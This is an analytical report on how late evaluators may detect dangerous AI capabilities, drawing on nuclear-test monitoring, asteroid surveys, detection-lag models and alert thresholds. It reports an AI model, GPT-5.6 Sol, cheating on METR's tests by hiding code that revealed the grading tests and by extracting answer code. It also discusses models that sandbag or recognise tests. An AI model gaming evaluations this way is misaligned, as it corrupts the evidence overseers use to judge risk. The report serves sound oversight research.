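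The process favours having government bodies write tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the work could require classified information. For studies of how much a model's publicly available knowledge helps someone make a weapon, and for hacking tests that need no special access, it favours funding several outside groups and possibly requiring developers to write some tests as well. The proposal concerns who writes tests, but it could also be a starting point for deciding who runs them.

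A common register would show which tests each organisation has planned or completed. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to publish redacted reports on their evaluations, give public bodies fuller versions, and register some internal safety tests in advance. Advance registration would make it much easier to tell "not tested" from "not disclosed", because a registered test with no published result would stand out. Gaikwad wants each benchmark to list the languages, jurisdictions and uses it leaves out.

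A detailed public register of gaps could help attackers choose a model. Keeping the most sensitive entries confidential would reduce that risk, provided someone outside the developers and the responsible agency could still see them. A register also doesn't make anyone fill the gaps it reveals.

Naming a lead evaluator for each danger would address that problem. The lead wouldn't have to run every test, but would have to make sure that someone did. Chemical weapons might get more attention if one organisation had to explain why no test results were public. But if the other evaluators withdrew, nobody would catch what the lead missed. A government body in charge of hacking tests might also leave out open-weight models. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding, which is one reason they want a larger market of evaluators.

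Deliberate duplication guards against a weak lead, but it uses up scarce staff. Suppose each evaluator has a 60% chance of detecting a danger that is present. Assigning one to an untested danger raises the chance of detection from zero to 60%. Assigning the same evaluator to a danger that someone else already tests raises it from 60% to 84%, a gain of 24 percentage points, if their misses are independent. If both have the 20% blind spot from the earlier example, the gain is only 15 points. Duplication is therefore better only if the expected harm from the tested danger is more than 2.5 times that from the untested one, or more than four times with the blind spot.

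A second biology evaluator, preferably using different methods, could be worth having before every gap is filled, because engineered pathogens may well be much more serious than some of the untested dangers. Some duplication is also needed to measure overlap, since a capture-recapture estimate requires evaluators to test the same model for the same danger.

The cheapest first step is probably a register, which a lead needs to find gaps and a funder needs to avoid paying for the same test twice by accident. But a register can list only the dangers that someone has thought of. To find others, Gaikwad proposes judging evaluators by how quickly they discover new categories of harm, separately from how thoroughly they search the known ones. An evaluator could then get credit for adding a category to the coverage table, even if its scores on the existing ones were unremarkable.

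## How detection networks elsewhere find and fill their gaps

A register of AI tests would show which dangers nobody has tested for, but not how serious a danger the existing tests could miss. Scientists publish estimates of what two older monitoring systems would miss. Seismologists map the smallest nuclear explosion that a global network would detect in each part of the world, and astronomers estimate what share of dangerous asteroids they have yet to find.

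### Four kinds of sensor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It still needs nine ratifications to enter into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified by February. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* lists four types of station.

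| Technology | Stations when complete | Best at detecting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Underground explosions | Can't show that an explosion was nuclear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Underwater explosions | Few stations, so each loss matters |
| Infrasound (very low-pitched sound) | 60 | Explosions in the atmosphere | Can't show that an explosion was nuclear |
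| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure xenon gas | Radioactive debris | Depends on leaks and wind |

Seismic stations matter most, because every known nuclear test since 1980 has been underground. They record more than 600 earthquakes a day, which analysts have to tell apart from explosions. An explosion pushes rock outwards and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake produces relatively more shear and surface waves. A large chemical explosion also pushes rock outwards, so this difference doesn't show whether an explosion was nuclear.

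The other technologies cover what seismic stations miss. The seismic network is least sensitive in the southern oceans, where detecting sound in the water works much better, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an American scientific assessment. Infrasound helps locate explosions in the air. Only radioactive particles or gases can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but they may reach a detector weeks later, or never, and they give only a rough location.

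### Mapping the smallest detectable explosion

The ground is always shaking slightly, so a seismic station can detect an event only if its waves stand out from the background noise. For each point on the map, seismologists calculate the smallest magnitude that a given station could detect there:

$$m_{\min} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{S V}{T\sqrt{N}}\right) + C(\Delta)$$

Here *V* is the station's noise level, *S* is how many times stronger than the noise the signal must be (often three), *T* is the period of the wave, *N* is the number of sensors at the station, and *C*(Δ) corrects for the distance Δ. According to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), combining several sensors strengthens the signal relative to the noise, so a 16-sensor array can detect waves a quarter as strong as the weakest a single station at the same place could detect. This lowers the array's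 detection threshold by 0.6 magnitude units.

One station isn't enough, because it may pick up hundreds of signals a day, many from local sources. The network needs at least three stations to locate an event, so its threshold at each point is the third-lowest of the stations' individual thresholds. Suppose six stations have thresholds of magnitude 3.0, 3.2, 3.3, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 at some point. The network's threshold there is 3.3, and it stays at 3.3 if any one of the three least sensitive stations fails. If any one of the three most sensitive stations fails, it rises to 3.9, which means that an explosion could be four times as large without being located.

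Published maps refine this by showing the magnitude that at least three stations would detect with 90% probability. The National Research Council reproduced one for late 2007, when 38 primary stations were sending data. The threshold was 3.8 for the world as a whole and 3.4 for Europe, Asia and North Africa. To convert small magnitudes into explosive yields, it used

$$m_b = A + \log_{10} Y$$

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons of TNT and *A* depends on the rock. In North Korea, where waves travel efficiently, *A* is 4.45, so magnitude 3.8 corresponds to 0.22 kilotons. In Iran, where waves weaken faster, *A* is 4.05 and the same magnitude corresponds to 0.56 kilotons.

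These maps rest on models, so seismologists also check them against real earthquakes. Pennington and Price, in *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*, used a global earthquake catalogue that includes events the CTBTO's network had missed. They calculated how often each station detected earthquakes of a given magnitude and distance, then combined the results for all the stations. They estimated that the network had a 90% chance of detecting events of magnitude 4.0 or above in most of the world. That is slightly worse than the 2007 map suggested, but they consider their estimate conservative because published catalogues leave out many of the stations' readings.

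They also found that including the auxiliary stations hardly improved detection. The CTBTO uses only primary stations to detect events, and consults the auxiliary ones afterwards to refine the location. Similarly, if a developer calls in an AI evaluator only after the developer's own tests have raised an alarm, the evaluator adds little to detection, however sensitive its methods are.

Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each drop of one magnitude unit, which gives another way to check a catalogue for gaps. About 21 a day exceed magnitude 4.0, so about 210 should exceed 3.0. A catalogue that listed only 100 of those would be missing about 110. The 2026 study of seismicity on 22 June 2020 used this kind of comparison to estimate that the catalogue it examined was complete only down to about magnitude 4.0.

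### When stations fail

Detection thresholds change from minute to minute. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that estimates them every 10 seconds, accounting for broken stations, lost communications and noise. In March 2025 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen made the network markedly less sensitive at four former nuclear test sites for about half an hour. After the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake that July, sensitivity around the epicentre was poor for several hours.

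Stations that haven't been built yet also keep detection thresholds higher than planned. According to *Estimating global and regional IMS detection capability* (2002), by the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR, only 35 of 49 primary stations were operating in July 2001. By late 2007, 38 were sending data. The National Research Council expected completing the network to lower thresholds by another 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units in Asia, much of Africa and the Indian Ocean, enough to detect explosions about 20% to 40% smaller. NORSAR (2007) pointed out that a purely statistical estimate of sensitivity doesn't show when an event is most likely to escape detection, such as when a key station is down.

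Repairing or completing a detection network can take years. A tsunami destroyed a hydroacoustic station off Chile in early 2010, and crews were still working to restore it in 2014, according to Earth Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. The last of the 11 hydroacoustic stations, in the Crozet Islands, was certified only in June 2017, after nearly 20 years of setbacks (CTBTO, 2017).

### The North Korean test of February 2013

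At 02:57:51 UTC on 12 February 2013, North Korea set off an explosion at its Punggye-ri test site. Up to 25 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection. CTBTO (2013) reported that day that member states had received data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. The first estimates gave a magnitude of 5.0 and a location accurate to about 16 km. By 15 February, CTBTO (2013) had used data from 94 seismic and two infrasound stations to revise the magnitude to 4.9 and halve the location error.

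The seismic waves looked like those of an explosion and came from almost the same place as North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009, but they could not show that the explosion was nuclear. Evidence that it was came 55 days later, when a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km away, detected two radioactive forms of xenon. A Russian station at Ussuriysk picked up lower levels. The two forms decay at different speeds, so their ratio indicates their age, and it pointed to nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier. When CTBTO (2013) announced the finding on 23 April, it was still trying to rule out other sources, such as a reactor.

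*Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2018) used weather data to work out where the xenon could have come from. It found two likely areas, one around the test site and another near the border between China and Mongolia. The source was hard to locate partly because nuclear power plants and factories making medical isotopes also release xenon. This background affects weak readings most, and the border area looked more likely when the calculation gave those readings a lot of weight, while the test site looked more likely when it relied mainly on strong readings.

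*Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* concluded that the xenon probably came from the test and escaped in more than one release, but its isotope ratios did not show which fissile material North Korea had used. The yield was also uncertain. For explosions above about a kiloton, the National Research Council's formula multiplies the logarithm of the yield by 0.75. Magnitude 4.9 then corresponds to about 4 kilotons in rock that transmits seismic energy efficiently and 14 in rock that transmits it poorly. North Korea's rock transmits it efficiently, but the estimate also depends on the depth of the explosion.

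Seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. *Review of scientific publications on radioxenon signals at IMS stations* (Kalinowski, Bourgouin and colleagues, 2019) reports that scientists immediately linked readings of radioactive xenon to only two of them, those of 2006 and 2013. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2017) found that xenon detected at a station in Japan after the January 2016 test was compatible with a delayed leak, but civilian sources could also have explained it. If the CTBTO had waited for xenon before reporting an explosion, its members would have learned of the 2013 test almost eight weeks late and might never have learned of the 2009 one.

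### An event too small to judge

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. It alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that a US official put the seismic magnitude at 2.75. China responded by urging the United States to uphold the moratorium on testing.

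The CTBTO confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. But it said the network could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level, so the data could not establish their cause. By the National Research Council's formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tonnes for an unmuffled explosion, and more for a muffled one. An on-site inspection might settle the question, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force.

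The CTBTO had stated its limit, so nobody could reasonably take its answer as an all-clear. The answer was closer to the kind of weak null result that some researchers recommend labeling "uninformative".

Seismologists can detect smaller events by searching for signals that resemble the recording of an earlier one. Using North Korea's 2006 test as a template lowered one Japanese station's detection threshold for the test site to magnitude 3.0, with almost no false alarms, according to *Waveform cross correlation for seismic monitoring of underground nuclear explosions* (2013). This works best for an explosion close to a previous one. *Recovery of low-magnitude seismic events* (2026) notes that the network is still more sensitive to events at former test sites. A test at a new site might therefore be easier to hide.

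### Counting asteroids that nobody has found

In 2005 the US Congress set NASA a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects more than 140 metres across. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) estimated that surveys had found about 38% of the near-Earth asteroids in that size range.

Astronomers estimate the total number of asteroids, including unseen ones, by first measuring how well each telescope detects objects of different brightness and speed. Fast objects are harder to spot because they leave a faint streak instead of a sharp point. Astronomers then simulate a population of asteroids and calculate how many the real surveys would have found. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) used records from nine surveys covering 10,033 nights.

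Another method is to count how many of the asteroids a survey detects are already in the catalogue. If 38 out of 100 are, the catalogue is about 38% complete. This is a version of capture-recapture, and it overestimates completeness if the asteroids that are easy to find once are also easy to find again.

Grav's figures suggest that this is a real problem. NASA's planned space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should detect about 77% of the asteroids already in the catalogue. Over five years it should raise the catalogue's completeness from 38% to 76%, which means finding 61% of the asteroids still unknown. Although the telescope uses a different kind of light from most ground surveys, it is more likely to miss the asteroids they have missed than the ones they have found. Some orbits probably keep an asteroid far away or faint for so long that any telescope would struggle to find it.

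### Objects hidden by the Sun

Ground telescopes work at night, so they miss asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction, where glare hides them. On 15 February 2013, three days after North Korea's test, an asteroid about 20 metres across came from that direction and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave broke thousands of windows and injured more than 1,000 people. No telescope had seen the asteroid coming, and the CTBTO's infrasound stations detected it only when it exploded.

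The Chelyabinsk asteroid exposed the gap near the Sun, but it was also far smaller than the 140-metre objects NASA aims to find. Surveys had found only a small fraction of asteroids its size, so they might well have missed it even if it had approached in a dark sky.

NEO Surveyor will observe from space, where there is no daytime sky, so it can look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. According to NASA's *NEO Surveyor*, it will find objects coming from the Sun's direction, as well as those ahead of and behind Earth in its orbit. It will also detect the infrared light that Sun-warmed asteroids give off, including dark ones that reflect little visible light.

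The telescope can't look straight at the Sun either, so it could miss an asteroid in the last days before impact. Its main purpose is to find objects years earlier, on safer parts of their orbits. NASA (2026) reported in May that engineers were assembling and testing the spacecraft, and that it would launch no earlier than September 2027. Technicians inspected its sunshade in July, according to Space Launch Now's *NEO Surveyor*. A five-year survey would therefore end in late 2032 at the earliest.

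Ground telescopes will keep improving in the meantime. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) estimates that the Rubin Observatory in Chile will discover about 127,000 near-Earth objects in ten years, roughly four times the number known in 2023. *Modeling the Performance of the LSST in Surveying the Near-Earth Object Population* (2016) found that combining Rubin's survey with the space telescope, as it was then designed, would be the fastest way to reach the 90% goal.

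### What AI evaluators could copy

Evaluators could publish a detection limit for each danger they test. For example, 500 independent attempts have a 90% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs in at least one of every 217 attempts or so, on average. An evaluator could report that limit alongside a null result, list the tools, languages and model version it applies to, and say what made it worse. Apollo Research named the problems with its test of Astra, but readers couldn't tell how much misbehaviour those problems might have hidden.

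Combining different kinds of evidence would also help, as long as nobody treats them as interchangeable. Seismic stations can detect an explosion within an hour, but it can take weeks to confirm from radioactive xenon that it was nuclear. Similarly, a benchmark can give an early sign that a model has a dangerous capability, and a laboratory trial can provide stronger evidence later. A developer that waits for the trial before taking precautions may act too late.

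Checking against known events is harder for AI evaluators than for seismologists, who get a steady supply of earthquakes, because few models have confirmed dangerous capabilities. Each confirmed capability could still become a test case for every evaluator. For example, Irregular could rerun its hacking tests of Astra with the tools and web access that OpenAI used, to see whether it also observes successful attacks on hardened targets.

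### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear explosion can happen underground, underwater, in the atmosphere or in space, and physicists know what signals it produces in each, so it is easy to see that the CTBTO's network has no satellites to detect explosions in space. The United States covers this gap with its own satellites. Seismologists can also calculate how strong the waves would be from an explosion at a place where nobody has tested a weapon.

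Asteroids are simpler still, because they follow predictable orbits and no one is concealing them. Once astronomers have measured an orbit well, they can usually predict it for decades. An AI model can become more capable after testing if someone gives it better tools or trains it further, so evaluators need to test it more than once.

Countries do try to hide nuclear tests, so detecting them is a closer parallel to detecting a model that deliberately underperforms. But the National Research Council's 2002 assessment found only two plausible ways to hide a test: muffling it in a cavity or disguising it among mining explosions. Nobody has a comparably short list of the ways a model could hide an ability.

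There is also no full list of the ways an AI system could be dangerous. Evaluators could simulate how many known dangers their tests would catch, much as astronomers simulate asteroid surveys, and this could reveal weak tests. But astronomers can simulate asteroids they have never seen because they know how asteroids move and reflect light. Evaluators have no equivalent theory for simulating dangers nobody has thought of, so their estimate of completeness would cover only known dangers.

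## How late a dangerous capability is detected

Evaluators who know which dangerous capability to look for can still find it months after a model acquires it. The delay depends on how well their tests cover the levels of danger just above the threshold, how often they test, and how long they take to report and act on what they find.

### How tests come to miss a crossing

Bova and colleagues estimate danger as the highest level that any test detects. The simple form of their model assumes the tests are equally good at every level. In the general form, each level *y* has its own detection rate *r*(*y*), which is high where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none.

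Suppose the AI system has reached level $y_t$, somewhere above the threshold $y^*$. Cut the stretch between the two into thin slices of width *dy*. The tests in one slice detect the system with probability *r*(*y*)*dy*, so they miss it with probability 1 − *r*(*y*)*dy*. The crossing goes unnoticed only if the tests in every slice miss. For very thin slices, multiplying all those probabilities together gives

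$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(y)\,dy\right)$$

The integral is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's present level. As in the simple form, only tests between those two levels contribute to it.

The paper's examples use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. One set of tests detects at four times the rate of the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce the published results. The table covers an AI system's rise from level 5 to level 10.

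| Detection rate | Crossings still missed at level 10 | Average lag when detected (units of danger) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | under 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.55 |
| 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 0.03% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 0.5 | 12% | 2.17 |

Mediocre tests do well if they cover the whole range. At a rate of 0.5, their total sensitivity over five units is 2.5, so they miss exp(−2.5), or about 8%, of crossings. If the rate falls to 0.1 after the first unit, the total is only 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9, and they miss exp(−0.9), or 41%. The more sensitive tests miss only 9% after the same fall, because they catch most crossings within the first unit.

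The last column can be misleading. When the weaker tests get worse above level 6, their average lag falls from 1.55 units to 1.27 because many late detections become misses and drop out of the average. If every miss counts as a lag of five units, the average rises from 1.8 to 2.8. For the same reason, an evaluator that reports only how quickly it caught the capabilities it found would look better than it is.

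### Where to put the tests

If all the tests sit below the threshold, they track the AI system well as it approaches the threshold, but the estimate can't rise above the level of the hardest test. The system then seems to have levelled off when it may be far past the threshold. Raising the threshold into a range with few tests is nearly as bad. With a rate of 0.1 per level and a threshold of 8, the tests would still miss 82% of crossings by the time the system reached level 10.

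If evaluators put all their effort into tests above the threshold, they eventually catch most crossings but lose track of how close a system is to crossing. When the system's true level is 5, the average estimate is only about 1.1 at a rate of 0.1, compared with 3.2 at a rate of 0.5 and 4.5 at a rate of 2. The first alarm would then look like a sudden jump that nobody had prepared for.

If there is a gap in the middle of the tested levels, the delay in detection depends on where the gap ends. If nobody tests between levels 4 and 6, no one can detect a dangerous capability that emerges at level 5 until the system passes level 6. If the detection rate is 2 per level from there on, the chance of still missing the capability falls to 14% by level 7.

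Bova and colleagues advise splitting a limited budget between tests near the present estimate and harder ones. Testing only near the present estimate works if danger rises steadily, but past estimates are probably too low, and evaluators who rely on them can aim the next tests too low as well. Evaluators who test only near a distant threshold see so little evidence of danger that they may cut their spending just as the system approaches it. Those who start late must reach the same sensitivity in less time, while knowing less about how fast danger is rising.

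The paper also simulates a developer that invests heavily in new tests at first and then cuts back under competitive pressure. The developer's estimates stay accurate until AI systems outgrow the early tests. The estimates then fall far behind, after people have learned to trust them.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that danger has only one dimension and that there are no false alarms. In practice, an AI system may score well because it saw the answers in training, and an early alarm may then be false.

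The model also assumes that a test added at some level gives results independent of those from the existing tests there. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption. Suppose 20% of crossings are undetectable by every test. With a rate of 0.5 over five units, the share missed rises from 8% to 27%. Doubling the rate would cut the share missed to under 1% without the blind spot, but only to just over 20% with it.

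In the simulations, old results stay valid as AI systems improve, but the authors expect real tests to become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. They also examined published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that the reported scores could not be converted into detection rates. The simulations are useful for comparing ways to arrange tests, but nobody can yet use them to calculate a real evaluator's detection lag.

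### From units of danger to months

To turn lag into calendar time, one needs to know how fast models improve. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months. Between two tests six months apart, it would grow by a factor of

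$$2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$$

A capability is about equally likely to cross a threshold at any point between two tests, so even a perfect test detects the crossing half an interval late on average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which is about monitoring AI agents in finance, includes the same delay in its formula for how fast a monitor can detect a violation.

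| Time between tests | Average wait after a crossing | Growth in task length between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 6 months | 8 times |

The federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require assessments every six months, and the proposal for embedded evaluators calls for reports at least every three months.

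Imperfect tests add whole intervals to the wait. If each round detects the capability with probability *s*, and misses in different rounds are independent, the average wait is

$$\text{interval} \times \left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With tests every six months and a sensitivity of 60%, a dangerous capability goes undetected for an average of seven months. Raising the sensitivity to 80% shortens the delay to 4.5 months, while testing every three months at the original sensitivity shortens it to 3.5. More frequent testing therefore seems to help more, but only if each round has an independent chance of detecting the capability.

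The four-month doubling time is disputed. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that it has shortened to about 3.6 months, which would mean 3.2-fold growth in six months. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate progress on messy real work. He points to OpenAI's internal research tasks, where the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, capability for work of that kind grows more slowly than the doubling time implies. A hacking task with a clear goal may be closer to the benchmarks.

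### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if the model completes some of METR's tasks and fails others. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. With time horizons doubling every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

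In January 2026, METR (2026) tried to stay ahead of improving models by raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the larger collection "nearly saturated". In March, METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. This correction is equivalent to less than six weeks of progress, so it matters much less than the shortage of hard tasks. On 8 May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

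A second problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any public model it had tested using the same software. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons, which differ only in how they treat the cheating. The last column compares each with a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours, about a working week, to show what they mean for detection lag.

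| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Distance from a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 7 months short |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3 months past |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 11 months past |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That is probably the best anyone could do with the evidence, but a model that breaks from the trend can't be detected this way, and that is when a warning matters most.

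Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR lacked long enough tasks only for measuring at a 50% success rate. It could still have measured the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, which is much shorter. This is a fair point about tracking progress, especially since METR finds that the two measures follow similar trends. For dangerous capabilities, though, the lower success rate matters more because an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, three independent attempts give an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

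A high score can also be hard to interpret. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, developers may be training on it. The evaluator then doesn't know whether the models have become too capable for the test to measure or have memorised its answers.

On 20 November, METR published results from a new collection of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete tasks that would take a person about a week of work. This roughly fits the old trend, under which a time horizon of 16 hours on 8 May would have grown to about 49 hours by 20 November. If that trend held, models would have passed a threshold of 24 hours around mid-July, four months before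 METR published a way to measure it.

### Where the rest of the time goes

Building a better test takes time and money. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's AI agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin had written off those benchmarks as "useless" by the end of 2025. Irregular released a harder benchmark in late June 2026, and US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified testing process.

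Another evaluator, EquiStamp, was asked to build a hard version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1–2 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

AI models can't yet design new evaluations for the evaluators. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to do this as part of its November update, and that its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Evaluators therefore need to start writing the next test well before the current one saturates.

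Even when a test is ready, outside evaluators have to wait for the developer to give them access to the model. Some told Axios that the time they get before a release has shrunk from weeks to days. Several evaluators may also have to share one connection with a usage cap, so adding an evaluator could leave less testing time for each of the others. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blames both problems on evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill.

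Running a test can take longer than an evaluator's access to the model lasts. METR makes six attempts at each task, for about 1,000 runs in total. These could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating, so the process usually takes at least one or two weeks. An evaluator with three to five days of access, as Apollo Research and SecureBio had with Astra, couldn't complete a measurement like this before release.

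Results then take time to reach the public. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February 2026, about two months after OpenAI released it, but added Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month that model came out. Some models never get a result, because METR has limited staff and doesn't promise to cover every important release. By August, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, which came out in April. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's report on Sol, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

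Someone then has to act on the result, and for anyone affected by the danger, a three-month delay in acting is no better than a three-month delay in detection. OpenAI acted within a day for Astra, but a developer close to a release date might look for reasons to dismiss the warning. Bova and colleagues list this kind of motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing, since a developer can detect a capability promptly and still treat the model as safe.

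### A possible late detection at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for AI research may show how these delays add up. A model reaches it by speeding up research so much that the company makes two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have much stronger protection against theft by then, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

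METR spent 11 weeks examining the claim inside the company and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement behind this estimate, which is that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

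METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the models appear to have crossed the threshold already. But METR attributes only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so if the pace of research has doubled, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold. The estimates range from well below the threshold to well above it.

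If the models did cross the threshold, nobody can say exactly when. The benchmark trend became steeper around October 2025, but METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since then, so the crossing could have come months later. The warning might be anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year late.

Evaluators who tested only public models would have been even later. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Without them, Mowshowitz says, one could argue that progress had jumped once with Claude Mythos but was otherwise no faster than before. A threshold based on the rate of progress also delays detection, because evaluators have to wait for several new models before they can distinguish a steeper trend from a single unusually good model.

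### Setting a warning level below the threshold

A developer can allow for these delays by acting at a lower level of capability, before a model reaches the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) quotes a framework that calls this lower level an "alert threshold". The developer sets it so that an early-warning test should raise an alarm if a model might reach the real threshold before the next risk assessment. The developer may also test more often or move the alert threshold "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate".

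This is the right principle, but the quoted commitment doesn't specify the size of the buffer or the maximum time between assessments. It also says that the developer "may" adjust them, so outsiders can't tell what would oblige it to.

The size of the buffer follows from the delays. Let *I* be the time between tests, *R* the time from a test to working safeguards, and *D* the doubling time. In the worst case, a model reaches the alert level just after a test, so the developer needs to allow for growth over the whole interval as well as during the response. If the test might also understate the model's capability by a factor *e*, because of weak elicitation for example, then

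$$\text{alert level} = \frac{\text{threshold}}{e \times 2^{(I+R)/D}}$$

For the imaginary threshold of 40 hours, and a test that may understate the time horizon by half (*e* = 2), this gives:

| Time between tests | Time to report and respond | Doubling time | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 months | 4.2 hours |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 7.1 hours |
| 1 month | 3 months | 4 months | 10 hours |
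| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | 2.5 hours |

Responding two months faster helps exactly as much as shortening the interval by two months. A developer could save some of that time by preparing safeguards before an alarm. In the last row, progress is twice as fast and the alert level falls by almost two thirds. If METR's findings about Anthropic also apply to dangerous capabilities, a buffer that was large enough in 2025 may already be too small.

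The formula assumes that the test will detect any model above the alert level. With less sensitive tests, the buffer also has to give them enough room to work. In Bova and colleagues' model, a constant rate *k* has a 90% chance of raising the alarm within

$$\frac{\ln 10}{k} \approx \frac{2.3}{k}$$

units above the alert level. If one unit is one doubling of task length, this takes 1.15 doublings at a rate of 2, so the alert level would have to be a little under half the threshold for this reason alone. At a rate of 0.5 it takes 4.6 doublings, and the alert level would have to be about a twenty-fourth of the threshold. Improving the test would usually be more practical than accepting such a large buffer.

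A low alert level means acting early. If the test is accurate, a model's time horizon would pass the 7.1-hour level ten months before it passed 40 hours. A developer that imposed its most expensive safeguards then would pay for them for most of a year without needing them, and might be reluctant to do so again. It could instead begin with cheaper steps, such as testing every month, and keep the expensive safeguards for a second alert level closer to the threshold. In the example, monthly tests would allow a second level of 10 hours.

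## How other monitoring systems deal with late detection

A developer that sets an alert level below a dangerous threshold has to decide how much delay in detection it can accept. Nuclear inspectors have had numerical targets for this delay since 1977. Health departments can use years of past outbreaks to check how early their warnings come.

### From weapon-making time to inspection dates

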